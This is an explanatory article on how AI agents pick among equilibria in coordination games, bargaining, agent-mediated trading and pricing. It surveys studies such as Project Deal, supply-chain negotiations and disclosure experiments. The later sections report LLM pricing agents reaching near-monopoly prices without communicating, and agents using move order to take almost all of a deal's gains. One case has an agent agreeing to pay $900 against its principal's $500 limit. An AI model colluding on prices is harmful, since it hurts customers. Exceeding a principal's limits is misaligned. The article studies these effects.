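Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, use a simpler game to compare standards of fairness. It is a concert game in which the friends' positions differ:

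| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Utilitarian welfare is the sum of the two friends' average payoffs, V₁ + V₂. Egalitarian welfare is the smaller of the two. Nash welfare is Nash's product of gains, which here is V₁ × V₂ because friends who miss each other get nothing.

If the friends can also follow a shared random draw and go to Bach with probability p, their average payoffs are 2 + 2p and 2 − p. The sum, 4 + p, is largest when they always go to Bach, while the smaller payoff, 2 − p, is largest when they always go to Stravinsky. The product, (2 + 2p)(2 − p), is 4 when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 4.5 when p is one half.

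| Welfare function | Choice | Row player gets | Column player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Always Bach | 4 | 1 |
| Egalitarian | Always Stravinsky | 2 | 2 |
| Nash | Toss a shared fair coin | 3 | 1.5 |

If the row player's agent follows the utilitarian rule and the column player's agent follows the egalitarian one, they go to different concerts every time and get nothing.

As in the earlier concert game, rescaling one player's payoffs can change which outcome has the largest total but not which has the largest product. The egalitarian rule also depends on units. If the column player's payoffs were four times as large, the two concerts would be worth (4, 4) and (2, 8), and the rule would select Bach instead.

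Economists have often wanted a welfare function to be resource monotonic, meaning that improving the available options should never leave anyone worse off. The egalitarian rule has this property, but the Nash and utilitarian rules do not. For example, if Bach were worth only 2.5 to the row player, the utilitarian rule would choose Stravinsky. Raising that value to 4 makes the rule switch to Bach, which lowers the column player's payoff from 2 to 1. A fourth rule, by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, is resource monotonic and does not depend on units, but its choice between two outcomes can depend on whether a third, unchosen outcome is available. None of these rules has every property people have wanted, so a developer could defend any of them.

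### When reasonable standards disagree

Stastny and colleagues sort games by how much room they leave for such disagreement. In a pure coordination game, such as the unmarked road, both players are happy with any of the best equilibria and do not need a welfare function. A bargaining problem has several efficient equilibria, which the players rank differently. An equilibrium is efficient if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other.

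When a bargaining problem is symmetric, meaning the players could swap places without changing the game, every impartial welfare function recommends the same solution. In the ordinary concert game, which is symmetric, both friends should follow a fair coin that they can both see. This is a correlated equilibrium, a stable arrangement in which players follow recommendations from a common source. Neither friend gains by ignoring the coin, since that would mean going to a concert alone.

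In asymmetric problems, different equilibria can be best under different reasonable standards of fairness. Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for cases where independently trained agents follow inconsistent welfare functions. Still, welfare functions don't support every equilibrium a player might prefer. If two equilibria had payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), the second player would prefer the latter, but it has a lower total, minimum and product.

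Much earlier research on cooperation between learning agents used social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation is hard because each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner. But these games usually have only one obvious way to cooperate, so agents that learn to cooperate in them may never have had to choose between standards of fairness.

### Cross-play between different standards

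Stastny and colleagues tested two learning methods in two social dilemmas and two asymmetric bargaining problems. The first method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, trains one strategy to maximise a chosen welfare function and another to punish. During play, the agent tracks how much its partner gains by departing from the cooperative strategy, and punishes when the gain is too large. The second method, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), has no explicit welfare function. Each agent accounts for how its own changes will affect what its partner learns.

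The social dilemmas were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player collect coins on a grid. A player earns 1 point for taking a coin of either colour, but if the coin is the partner's colour, the partner loses 2 points.

The two bargaining problems were a repeated version of the unequal concert game and a modified Coin Game with two kinds of coin. Both players must step on a Cooperation coin together to collect it, while only the player of the matching colour can take a Disagreement coin. Always collecting the Cooperation coin gives the highest total reward but benefits one player more. A standard of fairness that also values equality lets the other player occasionally take a Disagreement coin without punishment.

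In the social dilemmas, agents trained apart usually cooperated. In the bargaining problems, they did slightly worse than agents trained together when they shared a standard of fairness, and much worse when their standards differed. Nobody gave the LOLA agents in the repeated concert game a standard, but agents from different runs still settled on different outcomes, so an agent can in effect acquire a standard of fairness by chance.

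### Agents that can adapt

In the concert game, ordinary tit-for-tat agents had no way to respond to a partner with a different standard of fairness. In the modified Coin Game, they mistook such a partner for a cheat and punished it. Stastny and colleagues therefore built norm-adaptive agents, which have a list of acceptable welfare functions. If the partner seems to be following a different standard, the agent picks again at random from its list. It punishes only behaviour that it classifies as real defection.

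The table shows results from the modified Coin Game. A score of 1 means the pair reached the best outcome by at least one of the standards, and 0 means cooperation failed completely.

| Player A's standard | B maximises the total | B also values equality | B accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximises the total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Also values equality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Accepts either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

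When agent A was trained to maximize only the total and agent B was trained to favor equality as well, the score was 0.12. It rose to 0.69 when only B could adapt and to 0.91 when only A could, so one adaptable agent was enough to prevent most of the loss.

When the players swapped standards, the two standards did not clash and the score was 0.92. This makes sense if A is the player who gains more from the Cooperation coin. An A that cares only about the total punishes B for taking Disagreement coins. An A that values equality would let B take them, but a B that cares only about the total never tries. As in Clifton's game of Chicken, losses are worst when each agent has learned the standard that favours its own principal, and self-interested principals would be expected to choose that standard.

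### The price of flexibility

An agent that accepts either standard of fairness is easy to exploit, because if its partner accepts only one, both will follow the partner's. Principals therefore have a reason to deploy agents that accept only one standard.

In the unequal concert game, suppose each principal can send an agent that insists on its own preferred concert or one that adapts. Two adaptive agents are equally likely to settle on either concert. Ignoring the rounds they lose before they agree, the principals' average payoffs are:

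| | Column's agent insists | Column's agent adapts |
|---|---|---|
| **Row's agent insists** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Row's agent adapts** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Choosing which agent to send is itself a game of Chicken, so the principals face the same kind of problem as their agents, only earlier. Each principal wants an agent that insists if the other's will adapt, and one that adapts if the other's will insist. In two of the equilibria, exactly one agent insists, and each principal prefers the one where its own agent does. In the third, each principal has a one-third chance of sending an agent that insists, so one time in nine both agents insist and neither principal gets anything.

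Better training cannot remove the trade-off entirely. Suppose the row player's agent plays its part of an equilibrium that leads to Bach, and the column player's agent plays its part of one that leads to Stravinsky. The row player can then average at most 2. If it could average more, it would also gain by switching to the same strategy in the Stravinsky equilibrium, which would then not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the column player can average at most 1. Stastny and colleagues conclude that an agent can be more robust than this only by giving up its part of an equilibrium, which leaves it open to exploitation. They also show that agents that punish severely can do far worse than these limits, because each eventually forces the other down to the lowest payoff it can impose.

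The agents could instead discuss which standard to follow. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* points out that this leads to another disagreement of the same kind, since any method of choosing a standard favours one side. Sufficiently reasonable agents might still find a rule that both can accept, as people sometimes do. But training may not produce such agents, and it may already have fixed their preferences about how to bargain.

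An agent may also have a good reason to refuse an unfair offer even when it loses something by refusing. If others know it will refuse, they have less reason to try to exploit it. An agent could acquire this commitment through deliberate design, through competition during training or by imitating people who behave this way.

People's standards of fairness vary with where they grew up. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. The Center on Long-Term Risk article cites a study by Joseph Henrich and colleagues in which average offers by Western university students were usually between 42% and 48%, while averages across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. A proposer from a society where 25% is normal could easily offend a responder who is used to higher offers. Most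 experiments that paired people from different cultures found less cooperation than within one culture, but distrust of strangers could also explain this.

### Language models in the battle of the sexes

Game theorists call the concert game the battle of the sexes, and several groups have tested language models on it. *GT-HarmBench* contains 141 high-stakes scenarios with this structure. When each of its fifteen models played with itself, they reached the best joint outcome 47% of the time on average, ranging from 23% for GPT-5 Nano to 68% for Claude Opus 4.5. The average was 80% in scenarios where the options were equal or nearly equal in value. Two players who tossed separate coins would match half the time, so the conflict of interest brought these models down to about chance.

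Telling a model that its partner is a copy does not ensure that the two will coordinate. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that copies of one model, playing once without communication, beat an equilibrium benchmark in most kinds of two-player game. In the battle of the sexes, however, copies of open-weight models did worse than the benchmark. Two copies that reason alike will both insist on their own preferred option or both give way, and in either case they choose different options.

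When a game is repeated, players can reach a fairer solution by taking turns. People often do this, but early language models did not. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested five models from 2022 and 2023 in ten-round games where each player earned 10 points for meeting at its own favourite option and 7 for meeting at the other's. GPT-4, the strongest of the five, played with a simple program that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so the two matched in only half of the rounds. GPT-4 would earn 50 points this way and its partner 35, while taking turns would have earned them 85 each.

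When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5, or from round 3 as an outside observer. It did not use this ability when choosing its own moves. When they had it predict the partner's move before making its own, it began to alternate from round 5.

The same instruction helped in games with people. Among 195 participants, those who played with the version of GPT-4 that predicted first coordinated more often, scored higher and were more likely to believe that their partner was human than those who played with ordinary GPT-4. Stubbornness would have helped an agent whose partners always gave way, but it lowered GPT-4's score with a partner that expected to take turns.

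Models from 2024 differed widely in how well they coordinated. In repeated games reported in *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly by the end, GPT-4o coordinated moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

Communication did not reliably help either. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that language models coordinated less in the repeated battle of the sexes when they could exchange messages. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study included fewer of these games than of the prisoner's dilemma, where communication consistently helped. A decrease is plausible, since each player can use messages to press for the outcome it prefers.

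### Differences between developers

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest comparison between developers, covering 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models' coordination rates were fairly similar, ranging from 0.62 to 0.85. But these rates combine the battle of the sexes with stag hunts, a focal-point game and matching pennies, which in its usual form rewards one player for matching and the other for not matching. Models with similar averages could therefore still behave differently when interests conflict.

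Cooperation rates in social dilemmas and similar games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Part of the gap may reflect their opponents, since GPT-5 Nano played with other models as well as fixed programs, while Claude Opus 4.6 faced only fixed programs. But this cannot explain most of the gap, because GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time after a partner had cooperated in the previous round, compared with 92.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted cooperation better than its size or generation did.

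These habits also changed between versions. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. Two agents that work well together may stop doing so after just one developer releases an update.

Affonso's bargaining results are closer to a test of fairness. In the Nash demand game, each player demands a share of a sum and receives it only if the two demands total no more than the whole. Anthropic's models demanded between 32% and 41% on average, while OpenAI's newest models demanded more. When models from different developers bargained with each other, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51%. Most pairs of averages totaled no more than 100%, though individual pairs of demands may have exceeded it. Modest demands make agreement likely, but two demands of 32% leave 36% of the money unclaimed. If a modest agent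 meets one that demands 51%, the modest agent's principal gets much less than half.

More cooperative models did not demand less in bargaining, so a developer cannot infer from an agent's behavior in the prisoner's dilemma how it will divide a sum. Affonso's evidence on the strongest models is limited because only the 16 mostly cheaper models played with each other. None of these language-model experiments deliberately gave two agents different standards of fairness, although Stastny and colleagues did so with their smaller networks.

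### Threats that neither side wanted to carry out

Even agents that agree on what is fair can fail to coordinate if they hold different beliefs about each other. Clifton calls this the prior selection problem, after the agents' priors, or initial beliefs. Standard models of games with private information assume that all players start from the same prior, but separately trained agents may not.

In Clifton's example, one agent demands resources from another and threatens to do serious damage if it refuses. Only the threatening agent knows whether it can bind itself to carrying out the threat. Suppose the target would lose 20 by giving in and 100 from the damage. The target should give in if it thinks the chance that the threat is real is above 20/100, or 20%.

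Suppose the threatening agent believes that a reasonable target would put this chance at 50%. It expects the target to give in, so it binds itself and makes the threat. But the target puts the chance at 10%, so it expects to lose only 10 by refusing, rather than 20 by giving in, and it refuses. The threatening agent then carries out the threat, and both end up with the outcome they least wanted, even though each acted sensibly given its own beliefs.

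Experience may not correct such beliefs in time. Agents can rarely observe what another agent would have done in a situation that never arose, and many beliefs can fit what they have seen. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk article, a neural network's beliefs about others could depend on the random numbers used to start its training or on the partners it happened to meet.

A shared prior would prevent the disaster in this example. If both agents put the chance at 10%, the threatening agent would expect a refusal and would not commit itself. If both put it at 50%, the target would give in and lose 20. The two principals would therefore want their agents to share different priors.

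## Agents that trade on people's behalf

Haggling over a price is also a choice between equilibria. Suppose a seller will accept 40 or more for a bicycle and a buyer will pay up to 60. A sale at any price in between gives them a combined gain of 20, and the price determines how they split it. At 45, for example, the seller gains 5 and the buyer gains 15.

In a simple version of haggling, the seller names the lowest price they will take and, at the same time, the buyer names the highest price they will pay. If the buyer's figure is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise there is no sale. Suppose a bicycle is worth 40 to the seller and 60 to the buyer, and both name 45. Neither can do better by changing their figure alone, because asking for more or offering less loses the sale, and asking for less or offering more gets them a worse price. The same reasoning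 works for any price from 40 to 60, so each is an equilibrium. There are also equilibria with no sale, such as the seller asking for 70 while the buyer offers 30.

The table shows what happens when each side considers only 45 and 55, with the seller's gain first.

| | Buyer offers 45 | Buyer offers 55 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller asks 45** | 5, 15 | 10, 10 |
| **Seller asks 55** | 0, 0 | 15, 5 |

This is another game of Chicken, except that if both sides hold out, they lose a gain of 20 instead of crashing.

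Real haggling usually takes several rounds, and delay can narrow the choice. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein studied players who take turns making offers while the gain loses value. Write δ for the fraction of its value that the gain keeps, for a given player, after each round of delay. If the seller makes the first offer, the seller's share is

(1 − δ_buyer) / (1 − δ_seller × δ_buyer)

When δ is 0.9 for both players, the seller gets 53%. If the buyer is less patient, with a δ of 0.8, the seller gets 71%. Having a single equilibrium depends on both players knowing each other's limits and patience. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) describe the more common problem, in which each side's limit is private and the two must bargain to discover whether any price suits both. Many equilibria are then possible again.

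### Skill, information and habit

An agent can get a poor price for the person it represents because it bargains less skilfully than its partner or because it knows less. A less skilful agent may overlook other buyers, misjudge what an item is worth or accept a deal that loses money. Knowing less also weakens an agent's position. For example, a seller's agent that has learned the buyer would pay 60 has little reason to accept 50.

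Or training may have given the agent a habit of conceding early. Only this last cause is a bias in equilibrium selection, because the agent settles at 45 when 55 was equally available and it had the knowledge and reasoning ability to reach it.

Skill, information and habit can each cause a lopsided split, but their effects differ. A more skilful agent should do better as both buyer and seller, and against most partners. An advantage in information should disappear when both sides know the same things. Habit can cause a lopsided split even between two copies of the same model, which are equally capable.

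### Project Deal

The best-known test with real goods is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco let Claude models trade their belongings for a week. Claude first interviewed each person for under ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each person had a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack, an office messaging service, without checking back with anyone.

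The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people later brought in the goods and exchanged them. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

That market was one of four that ran in parallel with the same people and items. In two, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. The participants did not know about this difference.

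People represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These are large differences, about 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05. The price gaps may slightly overstate the effect of better haggling, since Opus agents could have picked better opportunities.

Both models got their instructions from the same interview, so unequal information about the people they represented cannot explain the gap. It is harder to tell whether the gap came from skill or habit. The extra deals suggest that Opus was better at finding trades. But when the models sold the same lab-grown ruby in separate markets, Opus opened at $60 and several interested agents bid the price up to $65, while Haiku opened at $40 and came down to $35. Haiku may have misjudged the ruby's value, or it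 may tend to set low asking prices.

A seller's opening price can have a large effect on the final price. For a folding bicycle in need of repair, an Opus seller suggested about $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they split the difference at $65. When Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer, it got $38. If two agents always meet halfway, every dollar the seller adds to its opening price raises the final price by 50 cents. A model that habitually opens low when selling will then lose money even if it makes no mistakes afterwards.

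### Did anyone notice?

After the trading ended, Anthropic showed participants their results from all four markets and asked them to rank the outcomes. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

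The survey included too few people to rule out that some of them sensed a difference. Still, they were looking at their results side by side, whereas someone in an ordinary market whose agent sells a ruby for $35 will not normally learn that another agent could have sold it for $65.

### Do instructions matter?

Some participants asked their agents to be kind to colleagues, while others told them to lowball and negotiate hard. Sellers with aggressive agents got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. The effect was not significant once Anthropic accounted for this. Buyers with aggressive agents paid $0.56 more on average, which was also not significant.

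The evidence for buyers does not firmly support Anthropic's conclusion that the model mattered much more than the instructions. Given the reported uncertainty, aggressive instructions could have saved buyers around $3 per item, as much as having the better model did.

The sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), further supports this conclusion. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and haggled on an open trading floor to get everyone a book they would enjoy. Anthropic later re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model again affected an agent's results more than its instructions did.

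Participants in Project Swap also ranked ten books themselves, so Anthropic could check how well the agents understood their preferences. An agent ordered a pair of books the same way as the person it represented 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well given what they knew, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about what people wanted.

Other experiments found that wording can matter a good deal. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which people from many countries wrote and refined prompts for negotiating agents, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations. According to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, "warmer" agents got better outcomes. Project Deal compared aggressive instructions with everything else, so it could have missed an advantage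 from a different style. Anthropic itself notes a tension between Project Deal's result and a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which an agent's results depended on who had written its prompt.

### Habits that favour buyers or sellers

The clearest evidence of habits comes from a supply chain study, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), in which nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba held 9,840 negotiations. A buyer and a seller bargained over how much to order and at what price, and the buyer knew something about customer demand that the seller did not. The prompts explained the payoffs and the cost of delay but did not suggest what to offer.

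More capable models wasted less. The weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6% and the strongest in none. Excluding the cost of delay, the strongest models achieved 98.9% of the possible gains and the weakest 91.0%.

Capability did not determine who got those gains. The next table shows how much of them went to the buyer when both agents were copies of the same model. The last column applies each average to the bicycle worth between 40 and 60.

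| Developer | Buyer's average share | Range across the developer's models | Bicycle's price at the average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 40% | 38–42% | 52 |
| Google | 50% | 44–54% | 50 |
| Alibaba | 70% | 53–91% | 46 |

The buyers' private knowledge may have helped them, but they had it whichever developer's model they used, so it does not explain why the shares differ between developers. Neither side was more capable than the other. Weak models may have made mistakes that hurt sellers more than buyers, which could account for part of Alibaba's average. Such mistakes are less likely to explain the result for Alibaba's strongest model, which was highly capable by the study's other measures but as a seller kept only 27% of the gains against the other developers' strongest models. Google's strongest model kept 48% as a seller and took 67% as a buyer. The low share for Alibaba's model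 is most likely due to a habit of conceding as a seller.

These habits may change with the next version of a model, and they depend on how the agents communicate. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers between copies of GPT-5 mini, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, so something in the conversation had been helping the seller.

Among models from the same developer, the stronger one won a larger share, as in Project Deal. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% and a GPT-5 mini buyer 35.2%. Project Deal compared only Claude models, so its results do not show that the stronger of two agents from different developers will get the better price.

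A single ranking of models would hide this dependence on role and partner. Yale University has announced an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models to determine which comes out ahead and why. According to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), Yale did not name the models or the winner in the announcement.

Liang and Xu's prompts also stated how patient each side was, meaning how much of a deal's value survived each round of delay. These numbers explained 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment's settings produced. As in Rubinstein's model, greater patience brought a larger share. A company can, at no expense, tell its agent to bargain as if it loses less from delay than it really does. Unlike an instruction to "negotiate hard", which changes the agent's manner, a patience setting that both sides can see changes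 what each expects the other to accept.

If both companies exaggerate their patience, the advantage may cancel out and the bargaining may take longer. The agents in this study already took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium, and at the stated costs the delay destroyed between 21% and 34% of the possible gains.

### When each side knows the other's limit

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving both agents more information makes bargaining fairer. The study used ten leading models, usually pairing each with copies of itself, and told every agent to maximise its own gain.

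In one experiment, a buyer and a seller exchanged two, four or six messages about a price. Under "coarse" disclosure they learned only whether some price would suit both. Under "full" disclosure each also learned the other's exact limit. The researchers scored each result as

4 × (seller's gain) × (buyer's gain) / (total gain)²

which is Nash's product of gains, scaled so that an even split scores 1 and no deal scores 0. A sale of the bicycle at 55 would score 4 × 15 × 5 / 400 = 0.75.

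With four messages, full disclosure raised GPT-5.1's rate of agreement from 70% to 93.3%, but the agents shared the gains much less evenly, and the average score of their agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24.

The player who started got most of the gain. The last message could only accept or reject, and the number of messages was always even, so the player who started also made the final offer. If the other side will accept anything better than nothing, that player can claim almost the whole gain. In two-message games with full disclosure, GPT-5.1 sellers got 97.3% of the gain when they started and 0.4% when they responded. In six-message games, GPT-5.1 waited until the fifth message to make its last offer, when its partner could no longer make a counteroffer, in 56.7% of negotiations under full disclosure and 16.7% under coarse disclosure.

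Models with the same information and position still behaved differently. In six-message games with full disclosure, Grok 4.7 sellers got 98.7% of the gains when they moved first and 17.4% when they moved second. Claude Opus 5.5 divided the gains almost evenly, with an average score of 0.92. Each model played copies of itself, so a difference in ability between the two sides cannot explain these results. The cause looks like a trained habit, and the order of play determines which side it favours. When only one agent knew the exact limits, it could still get less than its uninformed partner if it moved second.

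A second experiment extended the bicycle game to three buyers and three sellers, who each named one price at the same time. A program paired the highest offers with the lowest asking prices, and each pair traded at the midpoint of their prices if the offer was high enough. Under coarse disclosure, the agents knew how the buyers' values ranked and how the sellers' costs ranked, and under full disclosure they knew the exact figures. The table shows the percentage of the possible gains that five of the models achieved.

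| Model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

The program still matched the right buyers with the right sellers. For Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the pairs could have produced over 99% of the possible gains, but many did not trade because the buyer offered less than the seller asked. When exact figures were available, sellers on every model asked for more above their costs, and buyers on nine of the ten offered further below their values. A buyer who knows that the seller would take 40 may offer 42, and a seller who knows that the buyer would pay 60 may ask for 58. Each price belongs to a different profitable equilibrium, so the bicycle goes unsold. Losses were largest where a sale would have produced the largest gains.

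Full disclosure also lowered the gains when Erdogan and colleagues paired different models in the auction. The drop ranged from 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points across all six pairings of four models.

Exact information helped when agents had trouble finding a good trade. In another experiment, two agents bartered goods they valued differently. With two kinds of goods, full disclosure lowered GPT-6 Sol's gains from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. With ten kinds and far more possible exchanges, disclosure helped nine of the ten models. In the two-good market, some pairings gave the second agent more opportunity to take a larger share at the expense of the total. When both agents in these pairings ran on GPT-6 Sol, full disclosure raised the second agent's gain by 11.1 points and lowered its partner's by 22.5.

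### People with the weaker agent

People who cannot afford or choose a stronger agent may pay higher prices, though how much higher varies. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more in simulated retail negotiations, much less than the gap in Project Deal. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe using an agent as a trade-off between decision quality and saved effort, and a buyer may reasonably choose to pay an extra $2.45 rather than spend an afternoon haggling.

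The worst errors of weak agents are relatively easy to prevent. Stanford HAI describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent agreed to pay $900. A simple program that blocks any deal beyond the principal's limit would have prevented this, as well as many of the losing contracts in the supply-chain study. Software can also help weak agents bargain better. In *PieArena* (2026), where GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained business-school students, software designed to support joint intentions greatly improved weaker models but helped the strongest much less.

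An agent needs to know the limit of the person it trades for, but that person has good reason to want it kept from the other side, which usually does not need it. People may also do better if they spend longer telling the agent what they want, especially when the choice depends on personal taste, as with books.

A more expensive model may still tend to concede. A small supplier that bought Alibaba's strongest model for its ability could have done worse as a seller than with another developer's model, and could not have learned why from any single contract. Developers or independent testers could publish the share each model gets as a buyer and as a seller against several partners. Customers could then choose an agent for the role they need, if the marketplace lets them.

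Giving everyone the same agent would remove the gap that Anthropic found between Opus and Haiku, but buyers and sellers could still split the gain from a trade unevenly. Buyers received 70% of the gain on average with copies of Alibaba's models and 40% with copies of OpenAI's. A marketplace that supplied one model to all its users would therefore also be choosing, perhaps unknowingly, how buyers and sellers split each gain. The effects might roughly cancel out for people who buy about as often as they sell, but not for a family selling its furniture before a move.

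## Pricing agents from different developers

Rival sellers' agents can settle on one of many equilibria, as a buyer's agent and a seller's agent can when they haggle. But when the agents all represent sellers, no agent acts for the customers.

### When undercutting does not pay

Much of the research uses the same simulated market. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make, and both set a price each round. The cheaper seller gets more customers but not all of them, and some people buy nothing if prices are high. If the sellers met only once, they would both charge 1.47 in equilibrium. A monopolist who owned both shops would charge 1.92. The profits per 100 potential customers are:

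| Prices | Profits |
|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 each |
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.8 each |
| One charges 1.92 and the other cuts to 1.66 | 20.1 and 41.2 |

Suppose both sellers charge 1.92 until either cuts its price, and 1.47 ever after. A seller who cuts to 1.66 gains 41.2 − 33.8 = 7.4 once, then loses 33.8 − 22.3 = 11.5 in every later round. With δ again measuring a seller's patience, undercutting does not pay if

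11.5 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 7.4

which holds when δ is at least 0.39. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, prove a condition of the same form and show that higher prices require more patience. A price of 1.60, for example, needs a δ of only about 0.10. Sellers with a δ of 0.95, a common value in these experiments, can sustain any price from 1.47 to 1.92. The folk theorem says that such equilibria exist, but as Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, it does not predict which one the sellers will reach.

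If each seller considers only this high-price strategy and always charging 1.47, the choice is a stag hunt. At a δ of 0.95, a seller loses about 10 in the first round by choosing the high price against a competitive rival, but gives up about 215 in the long run by charging 1.47 when the rival would have kept prices high. The high price is therefore the better choice if the chance that the rival also chooses it is above about 5%, so both risk dominance and payoff dominance favour it. Real sellers have other options, such as cutting the price by a few cents and hoping nobody responds.

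### Identical programs

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple learning programs can find the high prices without communicating. Each program kept a table of how profitable each of 15 prices was after each combination of last-round prices, and updated it by trial and error. Pairs of identical programs earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopolist would make. If one cut its price, the other punished it for a few rounds before both gradually returned to high prices. When δ was 0.35, too low for the threat of punishment to sustain the monopoly price, the programs earned only 16% of the extra profit.

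These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that two GPT-4 agents told to maximise long-run profit reached high prices within 300 rounds. The agents occasionally wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war, and inserting a sentence like this into an agent's notes made it set higher prices. A repeat in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 produced an average price of 1.79.

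### Four sellers and four developers

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested what happens when the sellers in a four-seller market use models from different developers. The models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and a Flash model from DeepSeek. These were the developers' cheapest models, with reasoning off or set to the minimum. Each agent saw all four prices from the last 20 rounds but could not send messages.

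With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Undercutting is also more tempting, because a seller that cuts to 1.50 while the others charge 2.05 raises its profit from 20 to 34 per 100 potential customers and lowers each rival's to 8. Sustaining the monopoly price therefore requires a δ above one half.

Lee ran each of eleven mixes 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. The table shows averages over the last 50 rounds. In the profit column, 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit. In the last column, 100% means customers do as well as under competition, and 0% means they do as badly as under a monopoly.

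| Sellers | Extra profit | Average price | Runs in which prices settled | Customers' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 | 21% |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 | −19% |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 | 76% |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 | −11% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 | −1% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 | 32% |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 1 | 15% |
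| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 | 69% |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 3 | 85% |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 2 | 91% |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 | 94% |

The GPT sellers earned little when they had the market to themselves because they priced too high, not because they competed. In 14 of the 20 runs, their prices drifted far above the monopoly price and drove customers away.

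Gemini sellers also sometimes priced too high. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00, and in four of the all-Gemini runs the price stayed there, leaving each seller with less than half the competitive profit. A single seller that cut its price to 1.80 could have earned about sixteen times as much in the next round. It would have been better off than at 3.00 even if the others had then charged the competitive price forever. The agents nevertheless described the situation in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

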